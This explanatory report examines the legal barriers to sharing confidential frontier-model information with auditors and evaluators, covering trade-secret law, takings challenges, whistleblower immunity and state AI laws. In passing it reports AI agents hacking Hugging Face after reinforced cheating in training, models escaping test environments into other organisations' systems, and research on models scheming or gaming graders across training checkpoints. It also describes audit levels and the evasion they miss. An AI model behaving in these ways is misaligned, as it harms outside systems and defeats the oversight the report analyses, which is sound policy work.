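# Legal and practical barriers to sharing confidential AI model information with outside overseers

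## Who the outside overseers are and what they ask to see

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These developers have information about their models that outsiders can't look up, such as how they trained a model, what it did in testing, which versions they keep for their own use, and what their own staff fear could go wrong. Outsiders need some of this information to judge how dangerous a model is. Developers often decline to share it, for reasons that include trade secrecy, contract terms, freedom-of-information laws, antitrust law, security and the risk of lawsuits. How much weight each reason deserves depends on who is asking, what they want to see and what they may do with it.

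### The overseers

Overseers are outsiders who check a developer's safety. Evaluators test models or review a developer's own evidence about risk, usually under a contract. Well-known examples are METR and Apollo Research, two research organisations that examine frontier models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. Evaluators mostly need the model itself, in versions the public never gets, with enough background to interpret the results. Some evaluators are public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers then fixed safety problems the tests found.

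An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. This means examining the company as much as the model, so auditors want release checklists, records of who decided what, and interviews with staff.

Insurers have a narrower need, which is to price risk. Brundage and colleagues describe frontier AI as hard to insure because its risks are novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised. Some insurers exclude AI harms from coverage altogether. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits should supply the standardised figures underwriters lack, both for developers and for the businesses that build on their models. If that works, insurers could do most of their work from auditors' findings and would seldom need to see a training method.

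An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, so they can follow a lead without knowing in advance which document to request. A visit with a fixed scope gives much less access. In one case from August 2026, METR published an investigation by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk into an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's own account, published the same day, acknowledged that elaborate cheating had become more common in a training run that fed into the model behind the hack, and that the cheating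 was later reinforced. The short visit may explain the exclusion as well as secrecy does, but either way the public has only OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose.

A supervisor is a public authority with legal power to inspect a firm continuously and demand changes, as bank regulators do. It needs information early so that it can decide whether to step in. No US federal agency has that power over AI developers. A June 2026 presidential order created a 30-day window in which developers may show new models to federal agencies, but the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

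The government does have blunter tools. In the same month, it placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which in effect took them off the market while the company worked with officials on security, Fortune (2026) reported. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House task force told developers in October to report incidents. An Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications prompted the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The White House has also withheld information of its own, declining in August to publish its framework for evaluating models. Fortune quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling that decision "baffling."

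### What they ask to see

Confidential model information means any non-public fact about a model, its training, its testing or its internal use by the developer. Most of what overseers request falls into seven categories.

| Kind of information | Example | What an overseer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | The weight files of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | How the model works internally, and how it behaves after modification |
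| Architecture and training methods | The reward signals that steer a model during training | Whether training encouraged cheating or deception |
| Unreleased models | A version without safety guardrails | The worst the model could do if the guardrails failed |
| Hidden reasoning | The raw "chain of thought" a model writes before it answers | Whether the model knowingly games a test |
| Incident records | The file on the visa applications at Anthropic | What goes wrong in practice, and how the company responds |
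| Internal risk assessments | An unredacted safety case, the developer's structured argument that a system is safe | Whether the evidence supports the decision to release |
| Usage logs | The transcripts of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident | What models do outside a test |

Weights are the most commercially valuable of these, since anyone who copies the file has the model, and developers guard them accordingly. MINT Research summarises a technical report by Andrew Trask and colleagues on an outside evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an external evaluator received readable frontier weights so that it could keep its test questions from the developer. Training methods are nearly as valuable, because a rival who learns a recipe can use it without stealing anything else.

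For many questions about risk, though, an outsider doesn't need a copy of the weights. Incident records and internal risk assessments are often more informative, and most of them would be of little use to a competitor. Developers are more likely to hold them back to avoid embarrassment or liability. Some details are dangerous to share even though they have little commercial value. For example, a detailed account of how someone might misuse a model to make a chemical or biological weapon could help an attacker, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold such details for that reason.

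Hidden reasoning, intermediate versions of a model, and training data and rewards are the hard cases because they would help a rival and also bear directly on risk. Apollo Research argued for access to all of them in a July 2026 essay, *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, which MINT Research describes in detail. Apollo worries about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing cooperative. It expects this tendency to spike partway through training and then become hidden before the final version, the only one that everybody tests. Assessors would therefore start with intermediate versions, or checkpoints, and their raw reasoning in bulk. With deeper access, they would examine training data and reward models, and then records of how the developer responded to each warning sign. Those records matter because a developer who keeps correcting alarming reasoning may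 end up training the model to write nicer reasoning, regardless of what it then does.

Apollo concedes that handing over reasoning in bulk puts intellectual property at risk, and proposes doing the work on machines the developer controls. It also has some evidence that checkpoints differ. In one promise-breaking scenario, a late checkpoint of an OpenAI training run sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. The evidence comes from a single scenario and a run without safety training, and Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself. The result is a reason to examine checkpoints, but it does not establish that finished models are hiding anything.

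### Showing information and publishing it

Confidential disclosure means showing information to a named recipient who has a duty to keep it secret. Onward disclosure happens when that recipient passes the information on or publishes it. Many objections to confidential disclosure are really objections to onward disclosure. For example, publication could let a rival copy a developer's training method or help an attacker defeat its safeguards. Showing the same material to an auditor with a duty of secrecy would lead to those harms only if the auditor leaked it, lost it to a thief or had to hand it over to someone else. Those risks are real, but they are smaller than the risks of publication, and a developer can reduce them.

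Some objections apply even to showing overseers information privately. Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and that privacy law limits access to some datasets. A promise not to publish does not resolve the export-control problem. Brundage and colleagues also mention the concern that an auditor with several AI companies as clients will carry know-how from one to another.

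Companies in other industries routinely open their files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems, while the public sees at most a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI, with a full report for the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version for everyone else. As Apollo argues, a developer cannot publish the evidence for a claim such as "no intermediate version of this model was gaming its training", so outsiders can check the claim only by examining that evidence in confidence.

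The Gemini evaluation illustrates a drawback of this separation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing body led by Miles Brundage, ran unused test questions on the model inside a sealed computing environment, one of several techniques for showing information without handing it over. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research notes that nobody published a safety score, so the exercise demonstrated a method, but the public learned nothing more about the model. Overseers and developers regularly disagree over how much their contract should allow the overseer to publish.

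### How much access an audit needs

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous third-party check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and how its systems and practices measure up to relevant standards. The definition also requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", so work based only on public material does not qualify. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence a reader can place in the result. Each level adds to the access provided at the level below.

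| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets to see | What can still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through a query interface, with chain of thought and the scores behind each word choice; safety filters on and off; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
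| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; some training data; computing records; full safety cases; past incidents; staff across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; internal safety communications; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
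| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors get full access to a model's internals, including its weights, only at AAL-3. The paper considers AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible for now. A developer that refuses an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit to protect its weights is therefore objecting to access that the audit does not require. Even AAL-1, however, includes access to hidden reasoning. Auditors receive information about past incidents only from AAL-2, although it is among the most useful evidence of risk and among the least useful to a competitor.

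The paper recommends AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, its authors expected AAL-2 to be practicable by the middle of the year if someone invested in procedures to protect intellectual property. The paper also recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. Several of its authors work for organisations that might conduct or insure such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and they call their own cost figures highly uncertain. Still, no other source is as specific about what an auditor would have to see to support a given conclusion.

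### The White House accord and its deadlines

Access became urgent on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The signing followed a run of incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, along with testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

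Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of control. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same thing. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The accord is not law, though its text leaves room for later legislation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

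The September document contained no dates. On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. Its board committee "will aim" to meet by the January deadline to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

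The accord's reported terms also include nothing about what the auditors may see. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the document layer by layer. The outside firm is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the account mentions no right to examine models or records or to question staff, no duty of secrecy and no rule about publication. The type of overseer is left open as well, because the text allows an "auditor or evaluator" and the two normally ask for different things.

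Checking whether controls work as intended requires a good deal of access, because the auditor has to see what the company does in practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 auditor cannot detect a gap between a company's documents and its practice. An AAL-2 auditor can do so in the areas it examines, but needs months. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have had one month when the board committee is due to meet, and for most of that month the company may not yet have the minimum standards against which to judge its controls. Developers have so far granted access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the accord allows each of the six companies to do the same with its new auditor.

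## Trade secrets: does showing one to an auditor endanger it?

Long before it signed the accord, Anthropic argued in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), a submission to the US Commerce Department, that audits, especially by third parties, "can expose confidential and proprietary information, including trade secrets". It added that this could speed up the race between developers.

Anthropic made a similar point on 4 December 2026 in a letter to a House of Commons committee, which had asked about the redactions in METR's report on how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to hand over the unredacted text, writing that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the refusal makes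 METR's work hard for others to verify.

In its strongest form, the argument for withholding information from outsiders runs like this:

1. The information is a trade secret.
2. Showing it to an outsider weakens its secrecy.
3. Nobody can restore secrecy after losing it.
4. Therefore the developer should not show it.

### What counts as a trade secret

US law defines a trade secret in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended in 2016. The definition covers almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information, including methods, processes and code, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Since 2016 the test has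 depended on what rivals know rather than what "the public" knows, so a technique that every frontier developer uses is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three requirements for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret. An unusual combination of well-known parts can qualify, which matters for AI because a training recipe may consist largely of published techniques.

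The reasonable-measures requirement concerns the developer's conduct, but the other elements of a trade secret depend on the information itself, so some parts of a developer's files meet them and others don't.

| Information | Do rivals lack it? | Is it valuable because it is secret? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method, such as an unpublished way of setting rewards | Yes, until a rival works it out or someone publishes it | Yes, since a rival could copy it and skip the research | Trade secret |
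| Evaluation results, such as scores on a hacking test | Yes for an unreleased model; rivals can often test a released one themselves | Sometimes; scores show how far ahead a developer is but seldom how it got there | Depends on the detail |
| An incident record, such as the file on a model that escaped its test environment | Usually | Only the parts a rival could use, such as how engineers repaired a safeguard | Trade secret in part |

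The trade secret label is easiest to abuse with incident records. Under the US test, a secret's value has to come from rivals not knowing something they could profit from, so fear of embarrassment or a lawsuit doesn't make an incident record a trade secret. A lawyer could argue that rivals win customers whenever news of an incident gets out, but that reasoning would make every corporate scandal a trade secret.

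European law gives the developer a slightly stronger argument that embarrassing information is a trade secret. The directive's preamble treats harm to the holder's "business or financial interests" as one sign of commercial value, and embarrassment can cause such harm. However, the preamble also calls for a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and hiding a safety failure from an auditor seems unlikely to count as one.

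Much of the information that developers keep confidential is not a trade secret. A contract can still protect it, but the special remedies of trade-secret law don't apply. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains an example. METR read an unredacted assessment of whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine the work people gave it, and checked the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic had marked four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR still thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

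That check was possible only because METR had seen the missing text. Usually nobody outside the company can check whether the label is accurate. Kilic (2024) argues in *Into Uncharted Waters* that trade-secret claims have become easier to assert and harder to dispute, and that this gives excessive protection to AI training materials, data and code.

### Whether evidence of danger can be a trade secret

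Under both definitions, information that reveals a danger can still be a trade secret. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, doubt that a company would openly argue that a harmful effect of its system has competitive value. They are probably right about a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Their doubt is less convincing when the danger is that AI is speeding up AI research, because evidence of that danger also shows what makes the developer fast.

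Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the overlap. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

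The measurements behind these estimates could well be trade secrets, since a rival might learn from them which uses of AI are worthwhile. A rival seems much less able to build anything from the bare statement that a model may have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion. A developer that called the conclusion itself a trade secret would have a weak case, at least in the United States.

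### Sharing a secret under a duty of confidence

The second premise is wrong because neither law requires a trade secret to stay inside one company. Misappropriation means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. In the U.S. Code, it includes disclosure or use, without consent, by someone who learned the secret "under circumstances giving rise to a duty to maintain the secrecy". This rule makes sense only if a secret can stay protected after its owner shows it to someone who has such a duty.

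The European Union's directive likewise makes it unlawful to use or disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. Its preamble treats disclosure during legally required audits as lawful but preserves the auditor's duty of confidence. An AI audit under a voluntary contract isn't legally required, but the disclosure is still lawful because the developer has consented to it.

Developers' own researchers also know the training methods, which remain trade secrets because the researchers must keep them confidential. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Methods can likewise remain trade secrets when a few outside evaluators know them, provided those evaluators have equivalent duties.

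A developer risks losing trade secret protection if it shares carelessly, for example by sending files before the auditor has agreed to keep them secret, or by signing a contract that leaves the auditor free to publish them. Andrea Martinez points out that internal risk assessments also often contain proprietary data licensed from other companies under non-disclosure agreements. The developer may need those companies' permission to show an auditor their data.

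### What reasonable measures would require of an audit

Neither statute lists the measures that count as reasonable, and under the European test that depends on the circumstances. In a sensible audit of a training method, the auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing anything. The agreement would limit use of the information to the audit and name the people who may see it. The most valuable material would stay on the developer's machines, with a log of who opened it, and the developer would check drafts for secrets before publication. An incident summary needs less protection than a full training recipe, and treating both alike would slow the audit for little benefit.

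Anthropic's arrangement with METR follows this pattern. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In 2023, Anthropic proposed that audits should use the minimum information needed to verify a system, with strict controls on how third parties handle it. Farley and Lansang add other options, including licences for auditors and cryptographic proofs that let an auditor confirm a claim without seeing the secret.

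These measures preserve the developer's legal rights, but a duty of confidence doesn't prevent the information from being stolen. METR (2026) has reported two security near-misses of its own this year.

### What the law cannot repair

The third premise is largely true. According to the directive's preamble, an owner cannot return to its earlier position after public disclosure, and the effects can be "devastating". A European court cannot enforce an order against using the information if it became public through no fault of the defendant. A leak to a single rival is less final, because a court can order that rival to stop using the information, and European courts can do so provisionally before they decide the case.

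US courts can award the owner its losses and the wrongdoer's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, they can award up to twice that amount on top. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misuse, or should have. Deliberate theft can also be a crime. Under the U.S. Code, the maximum penalty is ten years in prison for an individual and, for an organisation, a fine of $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater.

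These protections help a developer less than they seem to, because most of the remedies come after the leak, and by then a rival may have trained a model with the stolen method. A court can order the rival to stop using the method, but the rival's engineers will still know what they learned from it. Damages may not help much either, since a non-profit evaluator could hardly cover the loss of a leading developer's best training technique.

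Misuse of a trade secret is also hard to prove. Companies train their models in private, so the developer may never find out that a rival has used its method. If the developer does suspect it, the rival can say that its own researchers had the same idea, and independent discovery is lawful. The rival's claim will often be true, because several companies are working on the same problems.

An evaluator can return a laptop and delete her notes, but she can't unlearn a method before she visits another developer. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, confirms that information an employee has memorised can be a trade secret, so having taken no documents is no defence for the evaluator. The developer must still rely on her not to reveal what she remembers.

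### An evaluator who visits two rivals

Such visits already happen. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Suppose an evaluator reviews Developer A and learns an unpublished way of ordering training tasks that makes a training run much cheaper. She has agreed to keep it secret and to use it only for that review. A few weeks later she starts work at Developer B. Under the US definitions, the legal position is fairly clear for most of what might happen next.

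| What happens at Developer B | Misappropriation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She explains the technique to B's engineers | Yes | She discloses a secret that she had a duty to keep |
| B adopts the technique, knowing that she learned it at A | Yes, by B too | B uses knowledge from someone who owed A a duty |
| She uses the technique to train a test model for her review of B | Yes | She breaks her duty to limit its use |
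| She finds that B already has the technique, and says nothing | No | B developed it independently, and she has disclosed nothing |
| She remembers the technique but neither uses nor mentions it | No | Remembering a lawfully acquired secret is not disclosure or use |
| She asks B sharper questions because she has seen more training runs | Probably not | She is using general experience, unless the questions give A's method away |

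The last case is the difficult one. The directive excludes from trade secrets the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work, and the Ninth Circuit's instruction also distinguishes personal skills from secrets. Both were written with employees in mind, but the distinction makes sense for evaluators too. An evaluator who has reviewed four developers should be better at the job than one who has reviewed none, and much of that improvement is skill. But a pointed question such as "have you tried putting the hardest tasks first?" could reveal A's method as effectively as a memo.

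A safety warning can raise the same problem. Suppose an auditor learns at company A that training with a particular reward led a model to deceive its testers, and then finds company B about to use the same reward. Warning B might prevent an accident, but it might also disclose part of A's secret. The safe course is to ask A for permission, which A may be slow to give because B is a rival.

A developer can't count on a court to keep the evaluator away from B. Under the U.S. Code, an injunction may not prevent someone from entering an employment relationship, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The provision might not cover an evaluator on a short visit, who may not be entering an employment relationship. Still, it suggests that knowledge alone is a poor ground for an order, and a developer that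 wants a gap between the evaluator's assignments will have to negotiate one in its contract.

These risks justify controlling access, but not refusing it altogether. If the mere possibility of an irreversible leak were reason enough to refuse, a developer couldn't show its methods to new employees either. The decision should depend on whether the value of having an outsider check a particular item exceeds the likely loss from sharing it under controls. For a complete training recipe, the loss may outweigh the benefit unless the overseer has a specific question that they can't answer without the recipe. Sharing an incident record will usually be worthwhile.

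Anthropic's behaviour is closer to this position than to the four-step argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company showed METR the evidence and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. It mainly restricted onward disclosure. The Commons committee was asking to receive the material too, and because a parliamentary committee can publish the evidence it receives, Anthropic had a reason to insist on conditions. White's letter instead refused the material outright and did not mention a private reading.

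### Reporting a danger to the authorities

Under US law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)), an individual can disclose a trade secret without the owner's consent, and without liability under federal or state trade-secret law, if they disclose it in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. The provision is meant to ensure that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue them for trade-secret theft, according to a statement quoted by the law firm Troutman.

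Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 case in a Pennsylvania federal court. A dismissed manager had sued her employer for discrimination, and the company countersued, partly because she had disclosed trade secrets to her lawyer through a company laptop. The court held that the Act's immunity covered that disclosure, which she had made under a court order.

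An individual evaluator can also use the immunity. The section defines "employee" to include contractors and consultants, and an employer must mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement with them. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees if it later sues that person.

For an auditor, though, the protection is narrow. It covers only individuals, so the auditing organisation may still be exposed. It covers only liability under trade-secret law, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract. The officials it lists are American, so it doesn't cover reports to the UK AI Security Institute or European regulators. The report must also be confidential, so the immunity doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

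The most important requirement is a suspected violation of law. An auditor may conclude that a model is dangerous and its developer's safeguards are poor without suspecting that anyone has broken a law. If the auditor then revealed a trade secret to warn a federal official, the immunity would not apply. But according to Martinez, California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. An auditor who believed that a developer had concealed such an incident would have a suspected violation to report.

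The European exception is wider. It covers someone who reveals "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, and it doesn't limit disclosure to officials and lawyers. A developer that misled its auditor about a dangerous model might be guilty of wrongdoing even if it had broken no law, but this is less clear for a developer that honestly disclosed the danger and carried on.

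METR's finding about the early-warning threshold did not reveal an offence, since crossing a company's own threshold is not in itself illegal. METR could tell the public because Anthropic had agreed to let it publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Without such an agreement, an auditor in the United States who finds a similar danger may need the developer's permission to warn anyone.

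## Laws that require publication, and the right to redact

Trade-secret law protects a developer from people who misuse its secrets, but it helps less when a legislature orders the developer to publish them. In the United States, a developer can challenge such an order under the Constitution, as Elon Musk's company xAI has done with a California law on training data. Its argument could make it harder for governments to force publication, but it is much weaker against a law that only requires a developer to show information to an auditor in confidence.

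### The Takings Clause

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property under this clause. Because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public, a developer can argue that a law forcing it to publish one destroys its property, and that the state must either pay compensation or not require publication.

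Courts assess such claims in two stages, as Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026). If a regulation eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property, it is a taking "per se", and the court needs no further analysis. Otherwise the court applies a test from a 1978 case, *Penn Central*, which has three factors:

1. how much economic value the owner loses
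2. whether the law upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner relied when investing
3. the character of the government's action, including the public purpose it serves

The second factor decided most of the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies had to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling it, and submit proprietary data. The agency wanted to use Monsanto's data when approving competitors' products, and a new law also let it publish some data to protect health or the environment. Monsanto said that using and publishing its data in these ways would take its trade secrets.

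The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. For part of the period, the government had promised by statute to keep such data secret. The Court held that this promise gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy, so the government would have to compensate it for breaking the promise. After the law changed, companies knew before applying that the agency might use or publish their data, and could decide whether the right to sell a pesticide was worth that risk. The Court therefore held that using or publishing data submitted after the change was not a taking, even though disclosure could harm a company just as much.

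Monsanto's victory was also limited to money. According to Musser, the Court approved a system in which companies first took disputes over the value of their data to arbitration and could go to court only as a last resort.

### When the companies won outright

Tobacco companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this "could reduce risks to public health", and the federal appeals court for the First Circuit, in New England, struck it down. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

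Massachusetts had never promised tobacco companies secrecy, but according to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from a legal tradition that had let them keep their ingredients secret. Because the law also gave the companies no way to claim compensation, the court struck down the whole statute instead of ordering the state to pay.

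The decision is a weak precedent because the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought publication destroyed the property entirely. The other thought the rule for total destruction applied only to land, but that the law still failed the *Penn Central* test.

In August 2025 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for the state in a similar dispute, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*. Oregon makes drug companies report their costs and prices, and it publishes even their trade secrets when it decides that the public interest requires it. The court applied the three-factor *Penn Central* test to the drugmakers' takings claim and found that none of the factors favored them. Judge Bea dissented on free speech but agreed with the majority on the takings claim. In his view, Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so nobody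 could reasonably expect absolute protection there.

The ruling matters for AI because the Ninth Circuit also covers California. But the drugmakers challenged the law as a whole, and Inverse Condemnation, a law blog, notes that Oregon had not actually disclosed any trade secrets, so a company with a particular secret at stake might do better. The drugmakers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

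### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including:

- where the data came from and who owns it
- roughly how many data points there are, and of what types
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
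- how the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when it collected the data and first used them

The law applies retroactively to systems released since 2022. It exempts some systems used for security, aircraft and national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect and posted a limited summary the next day. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. A rival that learned them could spot the gaps in its own training and copy xAI's successes.

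xAI makes both kinds of takings claim in its motion. Its per se claim is that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, and publication abolishes that right. Under *Penn Central*, xAI says it began investing in early 2023, a year before the bill was introduced, and expected the law to protect its secrets. It adds that consumers can't do much with facts about datasets, so competitors would benefit most. It also distinguishes the disclosure law from Oregon's, under which officials consider the need for disclosure case by case. xAI also argues that the law compels speech and is unconstitutionally vague.

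On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general. xAI had said that differences between developers' datasets matter competitively, but had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on its free speech claim, but that was not enough for an injunction.

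xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). AB 2013 therefore remains in force.

The judge was probably right about the trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their summaries. A developer can say that it filters data without revealing how. Hattingh also doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected a new industry to stay unregulated. California's position is weaker for systems released before the law existed, because a company can't go back and decide not to offer them.

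None of this settles whether a state may force a developer to publish a real secret, such as a complete training recipe. xAI lost the first stage of its case because it had not shown that AB 2013 required developers to publish such secrets.

### What three state laws let developers remove

Laws aimed at catastrophic risk mostly avoid the takings problem by letting developers keep their secrets. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but they may redact parts of these documents. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) take a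 similar approach. The New York entries below describe the bill that Hattingh analysed in September 2025.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, 2025 bill) | Illinois (Public Act 104-0538) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the developer remove? | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Sensitive information, including trade secrets | The same as in California |
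| Who judges the removal? | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a yearly check by an outside auditor |
| Who may see the full text? | The clause gives nobody outside the company a right to it | The attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security, on request | The auditor |

In California and Illinois, the developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the full text for five years. Both states allow only "necessary" redactions and let their attorney general seek penalties for violations. An attorney general could presumably sue over an excessive redaction, but would have to suspect it was excessive without having read the removed text.

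The Illinois law requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

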